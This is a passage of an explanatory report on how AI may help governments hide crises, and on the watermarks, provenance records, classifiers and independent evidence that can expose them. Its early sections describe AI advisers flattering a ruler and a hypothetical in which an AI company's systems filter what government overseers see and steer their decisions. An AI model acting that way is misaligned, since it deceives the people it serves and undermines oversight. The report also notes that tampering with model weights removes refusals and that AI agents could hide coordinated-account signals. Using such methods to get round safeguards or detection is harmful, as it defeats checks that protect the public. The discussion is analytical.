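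Copies of one AI model also tend to behave more alike than officials do. A single official with a conscience among 1,000 can leak the files, but if one copy of a model complies, most of the others probably will too. For the same reason, a model that reliably refuses could be a stronger obstacle than any group of officials, but only until the government switches to another model.

Developers can make refusals more reliable. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that Anthropic has since adopted his test to train and evaluate its models, and that newer models score better. Scores on scenarios used in training may overstate the improvement, so Hall wants new scenarios that developers haven't seen. He concedes that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's safeguards.

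Open-weight models make this easier. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on 585 harmful political requests, including requests to help with censorship and surveillance. Open-weight models generally complied more often than closed ones. When the researchers tampered with the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, the refusals almost disappeared. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused political requests most often weren't the hardest to get around, so a high refusal rate isn't a reliable sign of strong safeguards.

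Model refusals probably hinder a county office whose staff know only how to use a commercial chatbot, but they are a minor obstacle for a national government with its own engineers and computers. AI can therefore replace many of the people a government would otherwise need to write and read text, and refusals do little to prevent this.

### Should models refuse?

Hall makes a serious case against relying on models to refuse. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from a censor or from an office removing child abuse images, and the model often can't distinguish the two. A model that refused both would be useless for much legitimate work. If a private company decides which orders from an elected government its software will follow, it also takes power from people voters can remove.

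This dispute became practical in early 2026, when Anthropic opposed the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hall quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that an appeals court had let the designation stand. Whoever was right, the case shows that a government can penalise a company for refusing.

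### Rulers who blind themselves

The main counterargument is that a ruler who censors and fakes information also knows less about his own country. Officials who expect punishment for bad news hide it from him, as they did after the Zhengzhou flood. Small distortions compound as reports move up. If a flood kills 400 people and each of four levels of officials passes on 80 percent of the figure it receives, the ruler hears of 164 deaths. He could correct for this if every report were understated by the same proportion, but he can't distinguish the understated figure from an honest report of 164 deaths in another province.

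*The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) models this kind of distortion mathematically and draws on the gap between Soviet estimates and low Western ones. The gap is imperfect evidence of self-deception, because Soviet leaders may have published figures they didn't believe.

AI may make it easier for officials to deceive their superiors. Suppose Beijing orders a county to send weekly photographs of repairs to a flood wall. To fake them, the county chief once had to stage a scene or find a skilled retoucher, and anyone who helped could have reported him. Now he can generate the pictures alone. The argument that AI lets a smaller group hide more therefore applies to local officials deceiving national leaders, as well as to the leaders themselves.

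The political scientist Eddie Yang identifies a related "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. People who fear punishment are careful about what they write, so their posts contain less for an AI system to learn from. Yang tested this with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. According to his abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI censored less accurately where past censorship and repression had been greater. The drop was larger during crises, when people revealed what they really thought. More data didn't easily solve the problem, but information from the free world helped.

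A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) suggests that governments could train censorship models on posts from X or Facebook, but that this would help only partly. The obstacle Yang found for censors may be smaller now than when he first reported it, because current language models are trained on huge amounts of text from freer countries.

Better models help a ruler less with learning what people think, because no model can recover a complaint that nobody dared to write. Suppose a model rates a district as satisfied because its frightened residents post no complaints. The government then ignores the district, its problems get worse, and next year's data again show no complaints. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) argues that such self-reinforcing errors are likely to be worse in authoritarian countries, which have fewer open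 critics to correct them.

A ruler's AI adviser might also flatter him. Models trained on people's preferences tend to agree with their users, because people reward agreement. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* notes that this tendency has weakened in the newest models. Still, a ruler who had his own model trained to please him could get the same flattery from it as from his officials.

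A badly informed ruler can still hold power for a long time. Stalin's officials misled him, and he ruled until he died. Bad information makes a ruler's mistakes more likely, but other people often suffer the consequences.

### Can surveillance restore the ruler's sight?

Cameras, phone records and payment data could give a ruler information that doesn't depend on local officials' reports. A camera at Gyirong would show a wrecked port whatever the county government reported. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes a possible feedback loop in which surveillance produces data, the data improve AI, and better AI makes surveillance and censorship more effective.

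The best-known evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined government purchasing contracts in China with records of local unrest. After unrest, local governments bought more facial recognition technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest. To separate the technology's effect from other local differences, the researchers used weather, which affects how much people protest. Weather that normally favoured protest led to less of it where local governments had bought more of the technology.

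This is good evidence that surveillance helps a government suppress protest, but it doesn't show that the government understood its citizens any better. Facial recognition can identify a mother protesting outside a factory, for example, but it can't detect the lead in her child's blood. A ruler learns from protests where people are angry and why, so a technology that prevents them may leave him knowing less about what went wrong.

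Surveillance cameras can help a ruler detect a flood or a riot, which happens in one place and in view, but they are much less useful when a hospital withholds test results or a bank hides its losses. Local officials may also run the cameras, in which case the ruler still depends on them for information.

Predicting who will cause trouble is harder than watching a street. Suppose 10 people in a city of 1 million are planning a protest, and a program flags 90 percent of organisers but also 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag nine organisers and about 10,000 other people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers must choose between punishing harmless people, which causes a backlash, and missing real threats. It describes China as alternating between tightening control and abruptly loosening it.

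Chinese surveillance also still needs people. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes how the Communist Party's control still depends on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. Surveillance probably restores some of the information that censorship hides from the ruler, but most reliably about events that a camera can see.

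### Elected governments and companies

Elected governments find it harder to conceal crises because more people can expose them, including opposition politicians, judges and journalists. But formal checks don't always work in practice. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used for surveillance or policing in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. One such feature was human oversight that existed on paper but that users failed to carry out.

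The six systems were chosen partly because documents about them were public, so the comparison doesn't show how common these features are. But it shows why keeping a person involved preserves the check that refusal provides only if that person understands the decision and can say no.

AI can keep an elected government from noticing a crisis, even without censorship. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues warn that AI-written submissions could overwhelm agencies that ask the public for comments. Even if every submission came from a real citizen, officials could no longer treat a long, careful letter as a sign that the writer knew or cared a great deal. They could then miss a few hundred reports of contaminated water among a million fluent letters.

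Companies could hide their own failures, such as a dangerous flaw in an AI model, and may know much more about their systems than any regulator. In one of Hadshar's hypothetical scenarios, an AI company's systems filter what a government's own overseers see and gradually steer their decisions. This scenario depends on one company getting far ahead of its competitors. A government that buys AI from several rival suppliers would be harder to mislead in this way.

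### Tools that help the public

The public can use AI to find out what governments are hiding. Bereaved parents could have a model search thousands of pages of building permits for the firm that built a collapsed school, a job that might once have taken a team of lawyers. Hadshar expects AI to make the truth much easier to find, but also expects governments and large companies to have better models, more data and more computing power. The gap between them and the public could grow even as everyone becomes better informed.

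Safeguards can hinder the public too, as when American chatbots refuse to write flyers criticising repressive governments. A government with its own models doesn't face such refusals.

Hadshar's proposals include wider access to the best models where this is safe, rules that force developers to disclose what their systems can do, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection is the most relevant to the argument about labour. If AI cuts the number of people who know a secret from 1,000 to 50, each of them would have to be 20 times as likely to speak for the secret to be equally at risk. A leaker would also be easier to identify, because the government would have only 50 suspects.

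## Detecting generated media and fake accounts

Someone who calls a picture fake may mean that AI made it, that it doesn't show what its caption claims, or that a government is behind it. These are separate questions, and answering one can leave the others open:

- A genuine recording can carry a false caption. After the French riots of October 2026, a video of people looting a sports shop spread as footage from France. Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, traced it to a Nike store in Los Angeles in 2023.
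- A generated picture can illustrate a real event. AI made Eyal Yakoby's picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran, but the killings it claimed to show were real.
- A government can publish a false picture without anyone confirming that AI altered it. The White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong crying was certainly false, but The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) reports that Google's chatbot Gemini gave three different answers when reporters asked it to look for Google's watermark. It first answered that Google's AI had altered the picture, then that the picture was authentic, and finally that Google's AI had not made it.

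### How an invisible watermark works

Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID, uses two programs. After a model has made an image, one program slightly changes the pixels in a pattern that people can't see. The other scores any image for this pattern and reports a watermark if the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more marked images but raises more false alarms. The pattern can also hold a short message, such as which model made the image.

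Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, tested a version of the watermark that Google offers to other companies. They set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag about 1 in 1,000 unmarked images, then put marked images through 30 kinds of ordinary editing, including compression, noise and colour changes. The detector found 99.98 percent of the watermarks. It found 99.72 percent with each edit at its harshest setting, and 98.06 percent with the harshest combinations of edits.

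These are the developer's own tests, and they measure everyday damage rather than deliberate attacks. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, found that SynthID failed to detect a Google-made image when it was photographed on a screen (EBU, 2026). People have also published tools that they claim remove the watermark.

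Other companies' watermarks may be much weaker. In July 2026 Reuters tested Meta's new detector on 40 images from Meta's generator. The detector recognised all 40, but missed 55 percent after reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

Using a chatbot to run the check adds another source of error. In the Levy Armstrong case, Gemini's second answer did not mention SynthID, so it may not have run the check. The Intercept could not determine whether the first answer was a false alarm or the third had missed a real watermark.

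### What the checks settled in France

The most widely discussed fake from the French riots showed an elderly couple in their underwear near masked rioters, who had supposedly robbed them. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) tested the image with a public SynthID detector and OpenAI's verification tool. Both gave a positive result, which is very strong evidence that OpenAI's software made the picture.

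The watermark could not show whether rioters had robbed an elderly couple. Dominique Rizet, a police consultant for the television channel BFMTV, had said on air that he had just read about such an attack in a police message. Summers reports in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake* that prosecutors in Paris had received no report of one. The lack of a report would be an equally good reason to doubt the story if the picture had never existed.

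The check also didn't show who had made the picture or whether they meant to deceive anyone. An Israeli account posted it on 17 October, flagged as AI content. The director of the website Infos-Israel.News told the BBC that her team had made it with ChatGPT. Other users then shared the picture without the flag. None of this evidence suggests that a government was involved.

*Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées* (Loupia, 2026) reports that elected politicians and a police union shared AI images of the protests without checking them. One popular subject was a protester dressed as the Pink Panther. Full Fact's *Viral imagery of Pink Panther protester in France is AI-generated* (2026) found watermarks, garbled text and elements of old protest photographs in the images and videos it examined. A politician who shares a fake gives it more authority, but that doesn't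 mean the state produced it.

These checks would have helped President Macron, who complained about AI images of the riots but didn't identify any specific ones. The checks were easy because the creators had used popular commercial software and left the watermarks in.

### Why a missing watermark proves nothing

More companies now use SynthID. InfoQ (2026) lists OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, adds Apple. But *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* (2026) points out that many public models add no watermark. Anyone can also adapt an open model to make images without one, and images made before a company adopted watermarks don't have them.

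Even when a company marks its output, outsiders may have no reliable way to check. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication about online deception, looked for public detectors from companies that offer generative AI. Seven companies appeared to have none. Only one of the others had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator.

A missing watermark is stronger evidence that a picture is real if the likely forger would have used a tool that adds one. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a picture is generated. If 80 percent of people who make such fakes use watermarking tools, and the watermarks survive, finding no watermark should lower your estimate to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 percent. But if the only likely forger is a government office running an open-weight model that adds no watermark, your estimate should stay at 50 percent, because the watermark would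 be missing either way. A careful government can easily avoid watermarking tools, though the watermark in the March portrait of Mojtaba Khamenei suggests that governments are sometimes careless.

A watermark can also mislead, because SynthID marks images that Google's AI has edited as well as those it has generated. A witness who uses AI to brighten a dark photograph of a massacre may therefore add a watermark to it. A government could also deliberately run a genuine photograph through an editor that adds the watermark, then present the result as proof that the massacre was invented.

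### Signed records of an image's history

A provenance record can support a genuine image as well as expose a generated one. Records that follow the main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), are called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program calculates a short code, called a hash, from the image. It then records the hash and details of how the image was made, and signs this record with a secret key. The details can include the camera model, the editing software or the AI system, according to a Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes the image without adding to the record, the hash no longer matches.

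The record is stored in the file alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't copy it. Gowal and colleagues write that such records are often lost by accident and are trivial to remove on purpose. OpenAI uses both records and watermarks because a watermark can survive a screenshot and a record can hold more detail. According to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, software can sometimes use an identifier in the watermark to restore a lost record.

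Very few pictures carry a provenance record in the first place. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, reports in *C2PA content credentials* that its crawl of 6,845 images had found records in 15 of them (0.22 percent) by July 2026. A missing record is therefore no reason to suspect a picture.

Platforms often fail to use existing signals. In March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools to five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

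A valid signature shows who or what signed a picture, so it can't expose a staged scene. But a record with a trustworthy date would make it harder to pass off old footage, such as Mehr's clip of Khamenei, as new. A government with something to hide is therefore unlikely to include such a record.

### Classifiers

A forensic classifier learns from examples of real and generated media to detect the statistical traces that generators leave, so it doesn't need a watermark or the toolmaker's cooperation. Because it depends on examples, it may miss the output of a new model. Notebookcheck, a technology review site, converted one image from Google's Nano Banana Pro to JPG and removed its metadata. Two of six detectors then failed to identify it as AI-generated, even though Gemini's logo was still visible in the picture. One image can't establish an error rate, but JPG conversion is one of the mildest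 changes a picture can undergo online.

Small edits to real photographs are even harder to detect. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found that most detectors missed AI alterations in the newspaper's test pictures, and that most classified the White House's picture of Levy Armstrong as a real photograph. This seriously limits their use in exposing concealment, because a government could hide flood damage by erasing only the wreckage from a real photograph.

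The Times also found that the detectors recognised real images better than fake ones. Detectors still mislabel some real images, however. In spring 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five detectors on 15 authentic photographs related to the war between the United States and Iran. ScamAI labelled six of them AI-generated, ZeroGPT labelled three, and AI or Not labelled one. Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes, but 15 photographs are too few to show that they rarely mislabel real ones. A detector that wrongly flagged 18 percent of real photographs would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting all 15 right.

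Results like these also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tested detectors of AI-written text in June 2026, warns that companies can update the detectors without notice.

### Why most flagged images may be real

Suppose that 2 percent of the images posted during a disaster are fake, and that a detector is right 95 percent of the time about both real and fake images. Out of 10,000 images, it would give these results:

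| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake images | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Real images | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 flagged images, about 28 percent, are fake. The other 490 are genuine, and a government could cite the detector's result to dismiss any of them. The same detector is more useful to a fact-checker who examines only suspicious images. If half of those are fake, 95 percent of the images it flags will be fake.

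A watermark check does much better on the full 10,000 images. Suppose half of the 200 fakes carry a watermark, and the tool finds all of these but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other images, the rate Google used in its tests. It would flag about 100 fakes and 10 real images, so about 91 percent of the flagged images would be fake. It would miss the other 100 fakes, which are likely to include those made by the most careful forgers.

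### Place, time and shadow

Investigators can often check a caption without knowing how the image or video was made. Lee and Summers examined a video of street sellers who were supposedly offering goods looted in France. The earliest copy dated from 12 October, five days before the riots, and the street matched Google's photographs of the area beside a metro entrance in Madrid. Because the video was real, even an accurate AI detector would not have shown that the caption was false.

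These checks also work on generated images. A video that received more than 6 million views on X showed migrants hanging flags on the Eiffel Tower. Meta's tool found signs of AI, but there were also visible errors. The pole at the top of the tower doesn't match real photographs, and the people were too large for the platform. Summers found that a supposed aerial view of Paris on fire left out the Seine.

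Analysts can use the shadows in a picture to check whether it was taken when claimed. If the sun is at angle θ above the horizon, an object of height h on level ground casts a shadow of length h/tan θ. In Paris on 17 October the sun climbs no higher than about 32 degrees, so a two-metre signpost casts a shadow at least 3.2 metres long, and a picture in which its shadow is shorter wasn't taken there that day. A longer shadow doesn't prove the date, because the sun follows almost the same path in late February. The method also doesn't work under heavy cloud or at night, when much of the rioting happened.

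All these checks need something to compare the picture with. Paris and Madrid are among the most photographed cities, but a closed county in Tibet may have no recent street photographs. The checks also won't catch a scene staged in the right place and at the right time of day.

### Accounts that act together

Detecting AI text is a poor way to find government commenters. People wrote the 50c posts in the Zhanggong leak by hand, so even a perfect AI detector would have flagged none of them. It would, however, flag the many ordinary people who now use chatbots to write or translate their posts. Investigators therefore look for signs that supposedly unconnected accounts are working together.

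One sign that accounts are coordinated is that they post at the same times. Suppose two accounts each post in 20 randomly chosen minutes of the 1,440 in a day. On average, they will post in the same minute 20 × 20/1,440 = 0.28 times a day, or about once every four days. If they do so 12 times a day for a week, chance isn't a plausible explanation. But both could belong to football fans reacting to the same goals, so investigators need to compare them with ordinary accounts that follow the same subject.

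Account creation dates are another clue, since officials may open many accounts at once, as they did in Zhanggong. But real users also rushed to join Twitter when China blocked Instagram. Bursts of posts can also come from genuine users responding to the same crisis. An apparent burst may not be real, as David Thiel argued about the spam during China's 2022 protests.

AI agents could hide some of these signs. Researchers have not yet documented a large autonomous network, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on what such agents can do.

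| Sign | Innocent explanation | Can AI agents remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | People copy a slogan | Yes, by rewording each post |
| Shared timing or office hours | The same news or time zone | Yes, by giving each account its own routine |
| Accounts created together | An event brings in new users | Only if somebody creates or buys accounts well in advance |
| A burst after bad news | Real people react too | Partly, but a flood must arrive while people are looking |
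| Shared devices, networks or payments | Families, offices and VPNs | No, the operator needs separate equipment and accounts |
| The same message from every account | A shared opinion | Partly, but a network that never agrees achieves little |

Agents would be most effective at removing the signs that outsiders can see. Platforms can still check devices and payments, but the public has to trust what the platforms report.

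Generated profile pictures can also reveal links between accounts. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* describes a network of more than 100 accounts on X that targeted Americans and Canadians. Several accounts used slightly different pictures of what looked like the same man, and this happened with more than one man. The investigators inferred that the operators had probably used Midjourney. It makes four images per prompt, so three lookalikes suggest that a fourth account may exist. Operators could remove this clue by varying their prompts.

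The lookalikes connected the accounts to one another, but not to a government. Meta and OpenAI later attributed the campaign to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm. Journalists at the New York Times and Haaretz, together with the watchdog group FakeReporter, then revealed that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for it. Identifying the funder required evidence about money, which better image analysis could not have provided.

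### Recording safely

Alimardani and Rigot argue that fact-checkers who label fakes one at a time will always be behind. They would rather help witnesses make recordings that can withstand accusations of fakery. Apps such as ProofMode and Tella let people record and encrypt evidence, and control the identifying data attached to it. Briar passes messages directly between devices when a government cuts the network. Archives that keep copies in several places, such as the Syrian Archive, which documents war crimes, protect recordings from attacks on a single server.

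The details that make a recording convincing can also endanger the person who made it. An exact time and location may show which balcony a video came from, and a camera model may match the phone that police find there. Encryption doesn't help if a guard at a checkpoint like Iran's forces someone to unlock her phone, and having the app may arouse suspicion.

As a compromise, a witness can send the full recording to a trusted archive abroad, delete it from the phone and publish only a copy without the identifying data. The witness or the archive can also publish the recording's hash immediately. The hash doesn't reveal what the recording shows, but it later proves that the file existed on that date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the recording was genuine, and the public still has to trust the archive about the details it withholds.

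Alimardani and Rigot want platforms to preserve provenance records when people upload files. This would make genuine footage harder to dismiss, but it could endanger a witness who doesn't know her phone has stored her location. Cameras and apps could reduce this risk by leaving out names and exact locations unless the user chooses to add them.

### What labelling laws require

The transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter duties for obvious art and satire. A similar duty covers AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. These requirements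 are narrower than EBU's description of the rules, which says that all AI-generated or modified content must be labelled.

These rules partly bind governments. The Act counts public authorities among the users of AI, so a town hall that posted a generated video of an undamaged port would have to disclose that the video was generated. But the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it lets each member state decide how far its public bodies can be fined.

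China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025. AI services must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead the public, and a hidden record that identifies the provider. Platforms must check for the hidden record and warn users about content that is, or may be, generated. Users must declare any generated content they post, and nobody may maliciously remove a label. If a user asks for a file without a visible label, the service can supply it as long as it keeps a log of the request for at least six months.

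The Chinese measures contain no general exemption for government offices. The duties on AI services wouldn't apply to an office that runs a model only for its own staff, because it isn't offering a service to the public. But the office would still have to declare that a video was generated when posting it on Weibo. Enforcement is a bigger problem because it falls largely to the internet regulator, whose offices in Hangzhou managed undercover commenters after Li Wenliang's death. The measures also don't apply to comments that officials write themselves, even when the officials pose as ordinary citizens.

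## Detecting a hidden crisis from independent evidence

A crisis leaves traces that the government doesn't control. Fallout from Chernobyl set off monitors in Sweden three days before the May Day parade in Kyiv, so observers could detect the accident without proving that pictures of the parade were misleading. Observers can work out what else should be true if the official account is right, then check it against independent evidence. Unlike media forensics, this method also works when a scene is staged or when a government publishes no pictures.

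| Evidence | Crises it can reveal | How soon | How a state can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time light | Power cuts, exaggerated economic growth | Days for a power cut, years for growth | With difficulty, for example by lighting empty streets |
| Excess deaths | Epidemics, famines, very large massacres | Weeks or months | Stop publishing death records, or falsify them |
| Internet measurements | Shutdowns, and so possible crackdowns | Minutes to hours | Keep machines connected but deny people access |
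| Satellite images | Fresh graves, wrecked buildings, floods | About a day in clear weather | Press companies to withhold images |
| Named lists of victims | Massacres, deaths in custody | Weeks to years | Threaten families, cut communications |

### Growth figures and night-time light

A government can falsify its growth figure more easily than it can change how brightly the country shines at night. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the reported GDP of 184 countries with satellite measurements of their night-time light from 1992 to 2013, and used Freedom House's ratings of how free each country was.

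More economic activity generally produces more light. Suppose that when light grows by L percent, true GDP grows by βL percent. An honest government reports βL, and one that exaggerates growth by a fraction σ reports (1 + σ)βL. Nobody can observe true growth, but if β is the same in democracies and autocracies, and democracies report honestly, comparing the growth that each group reports for the same increase in light gives σ for autocracies.

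For example, if a 10 percent increase in light goes with reported growth of 3 percent in democracies and 4.05 percent in autocracies, then 1 + σ = 4.05/3 = 1.35, so the autocracies overstate their growth by 35 percent. The inputs are invented, but 35 percent is Martinez's main estimate. An autocracy that really grew by 2 percent would typically report 2.7 percent. After ten such years, it would report total growth of 31 percent, when the true figure was 22 percent.

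The weak point is the assumption about β. Farming and many services give off little light, and the satellites of the time couldn't measure differences in brightness between the brightest city centres. A country can also become brighter by electrifying its villages without becoming much richer. If autocracies and democracies differ in these ways, honest figures could produce the same gap. Martinez found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and statistical capacity did not explain the gap. It was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth, before elections and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid. Losing eligibility for aid gives a country no reason to change its street lighting, so the larger gap after that loss is probably the best evidence of manipulation.

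The method is much less useful for showing that a particular government hid a bad year, because the estimate is an average and light fluctuates for many reasons. The simple formula also describes exaggerated growth better than a hidden recession, since multiplying a 2 percent fall by 1.35 would make the fall look worse.

Elected governments may also exaggerate growth. A team including the economist Ho Fai Chan used night-time light to check growth figures in democracies and found that overstating growth by about 1 percent was associated with a later rise of about 0.5 percent in voters' support for the government.

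### Excess deaths

Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected in normal times. Counting them doesn't require trusting the cause written on a death certificate, which is useful when a government understates an epidemic.

Russia's coronavirus task force reported about 57,000 deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. But Rosstat, the state statistics agency, recorded 2,138,586 deaths from all causes that year, compared with 1,798,307 in 2019. If 2020 would otherwise have been like 2019, the calculation is:

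Excess deaths = 2,138,586 − 1,798,307 = 340,279

This is about six times the task force's figure, but the estimate depends on the baseline. Deaths had fallen by about 31,000 between 2018 and 2019, and if the baseline assumes they would have fallen by as much again, the excess is about 371,000. Some of these people died of other causes, for instance because overcrowded hospitals couldn't treat them. The gap wasn't necessarily all deceit, since the task force left out many infected people whose deaths doctors had attributed to another cause. But its figure was far too low even by another official standard, Rosstat's broader count of about 162,000 people who died with the virus.

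Outsiders could see the problem within weeks from Rosstat's monthly totals, but only because the government kept publishing them, which a more careful government can stop doing. In 2023 the Chinese province of Zhejiang reported 171,000 cremations in the first quarter, about 73 percent more than a year earlier. China had just abandoned its COVID restrictions. The figures then disappeared from the official website.

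Smaller crises don't show up in national totals. About 150,000 people died in Russia in an average month of 2019. Even if deaths were random, the monthly total would typically vary by about 390 (√150,000), and influenza and heatwaves make the real variation much larger. A massacre of 200 people would be undetectable in the national total, though it would stand out in a small town's.

### Machines that stop answering

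Researchers can detect an internet shutdown from abroad by sending short messages to a country's computers and counting the replies. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) used scans by the company Censys, in which the number of visible Iranian machines fell 95 percent, from about 935,000 to 46,000, by 12 January. The scan data was missing from 9 to 11 January, so the study used other reports to date the start to the evening of the 8th. The scans can also keep counting a machine for a while after it stops answering, and the raw count gave the right starting date for only one of the year's two shutdowns.

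An internet outage may mean something is wrong, but it doesn't show what. Cables break, and some governments cut the internet to stop pupils cheating in exams. In Iran, connections collapsed across all kinds of operators at once, so a broken cable is an unlikely explanation.

It is harder to tell when a shutdown has ended. According to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026), far more of Iran's networks began responding on 26 January, but by then the government was allowing international access only to approved users and services. An observer who counted only these responses would have thought the country was back online.

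### Satellite images and the Iran war

The American company Planet Labs photographs most of the world's land about once a day. Christoph Koettl, an investigator at the New York Times, has used satellite images to find a mass grave in Burundi, and his team used them to rebut Russia's claim that the killings in Bucha, Ukraine, happened after its soldiers left (Koettl, in *What U.S. Restrictions on Satellite Imagery Mean for Iran Reporting*).

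Satellite images also helped establish who had bombed the school in Minab. They showed that a precision weapon had hit it, and journalists used videos to identify the type of missile, as the Global Investigative Journalism Network describes in *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

American companies then restricted images of the region. The *Columbia Journalism Review* gives the fullest account of the first months, in CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026):

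- On 6 March Planet began holding back new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for four days.
- On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran.
- On 4 April it began withholding images indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March. It told customers that the US government had asked all providers to do this voluntarily.
- By early July it had reopened about 250,000 of the withheld images, according to Kener (2026), in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*.

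In October the reseller Apollo Mapping told customers that the areas for which it couldn't supply images had shrunk significantly, but in November *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) described limits covering wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Planet's competitor Vantor also restricted access, but said the government hadn't contacted it, according to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026).

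The stated reason for the indefinite hold on the images was that Iran might use them to attack American troops. That is a legitimate concern, but Sam Lair, a weapons researcher, told CJR that a two-week delay would have addressed it. He guessed that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassment. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from American companies, and Iran had other suppliers. The government's motive remains uncertain, but the restrictions made its account of the war harder to check.

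In the terms used for Chinese censorship, this was friction, because it made images harder to get but did not block access to them. Journalists could still buy images from the European company Airbus or use free ones from Copernicus, the European Union's satellite programme. American law lets the government order companies to withhold images, but it has never formally used this power. In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution.

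Free satellite images show much less detail. The sharpest optical images from Copernicus have pixels ten metres across, so a grave two metres long and one metre wide covers 2 percent of a pixel. Investigators can see a flattened neighbourhood or a large new cemetery in them, but not a few graves. Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) reports that the EU confirmed restrictions on these images, and that an investigation had documented a 24-hour delay for images of Gaza and the West Bank.

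### The names of the dead

Named lists take much longer to compile but contain claims that people can check individually. A neighbour can say that a supposed victim is alive, or that a real one is missing from the list. HRANA's record of Iran's January crackdown, *The Crimson Winter*, confirms 7,007 deaths over 50 days, including 236 children and 207 members of the military and government forces. Another 11,744 cases were still under review. HRANA published 4,555 names, according to the National Iranian American Council's *A Name-Based Reckoning*. HRANA withholds names when publishing them would put relatives or witnesses at too much risk.

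The government acknowledged 3,117 deaths and published its own list, which had 2,986 names at first and later 3,038. RFE/RL's *Iran Publishes Protest Death List* reports that HRANA found the list contained duplicates and misspellings and omitted the times, places and causes of death.

Comparing two lists of victims can give an estimate of how many are on neither. In the simplest version of this method, if the government's list contains half the people on an independent list, it probably contains about half of all the dead. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a more elaborate version. The Norway-based group Iran Human Rights said that roughly half of its confirmed victims were missing from the official list of 2,986, which would imply a total of about 6,000 dead.

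But the opposition broadcaster Iran International found fewer than 100 of its 6,634 names on the same list (Iran International's *Thousands of protest deaths missing from Iran's official tally* (2026)). The same calculation gives more than 6,634 × 2,986/100, or 198,000 deaths, several times the largest widely reported estimates.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. If officials leave out victims whom their critics have already named, the estimate will be too high. If frightened families stay off both lists, it will be too low. Different spellings of the same name also cause missed matches. So neither 6,000 nor 198,000 is a sound estimate of the toll.

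Threats to families make lists of victims less accurate. Kurdistan Human Rights Network's *Kurdish citizens killed in protests across Iran* (2026) reports that some families had to accept a false cause of death, such as a fall from a height, before they could recover a body. Others were pressured to say that the dead person had belonged to the Basij militia. A false cause of death can keep a victim off a list of people shot by the security forces, but it wouldn't affect an honest count of excess deaths, because the death is still recorded.

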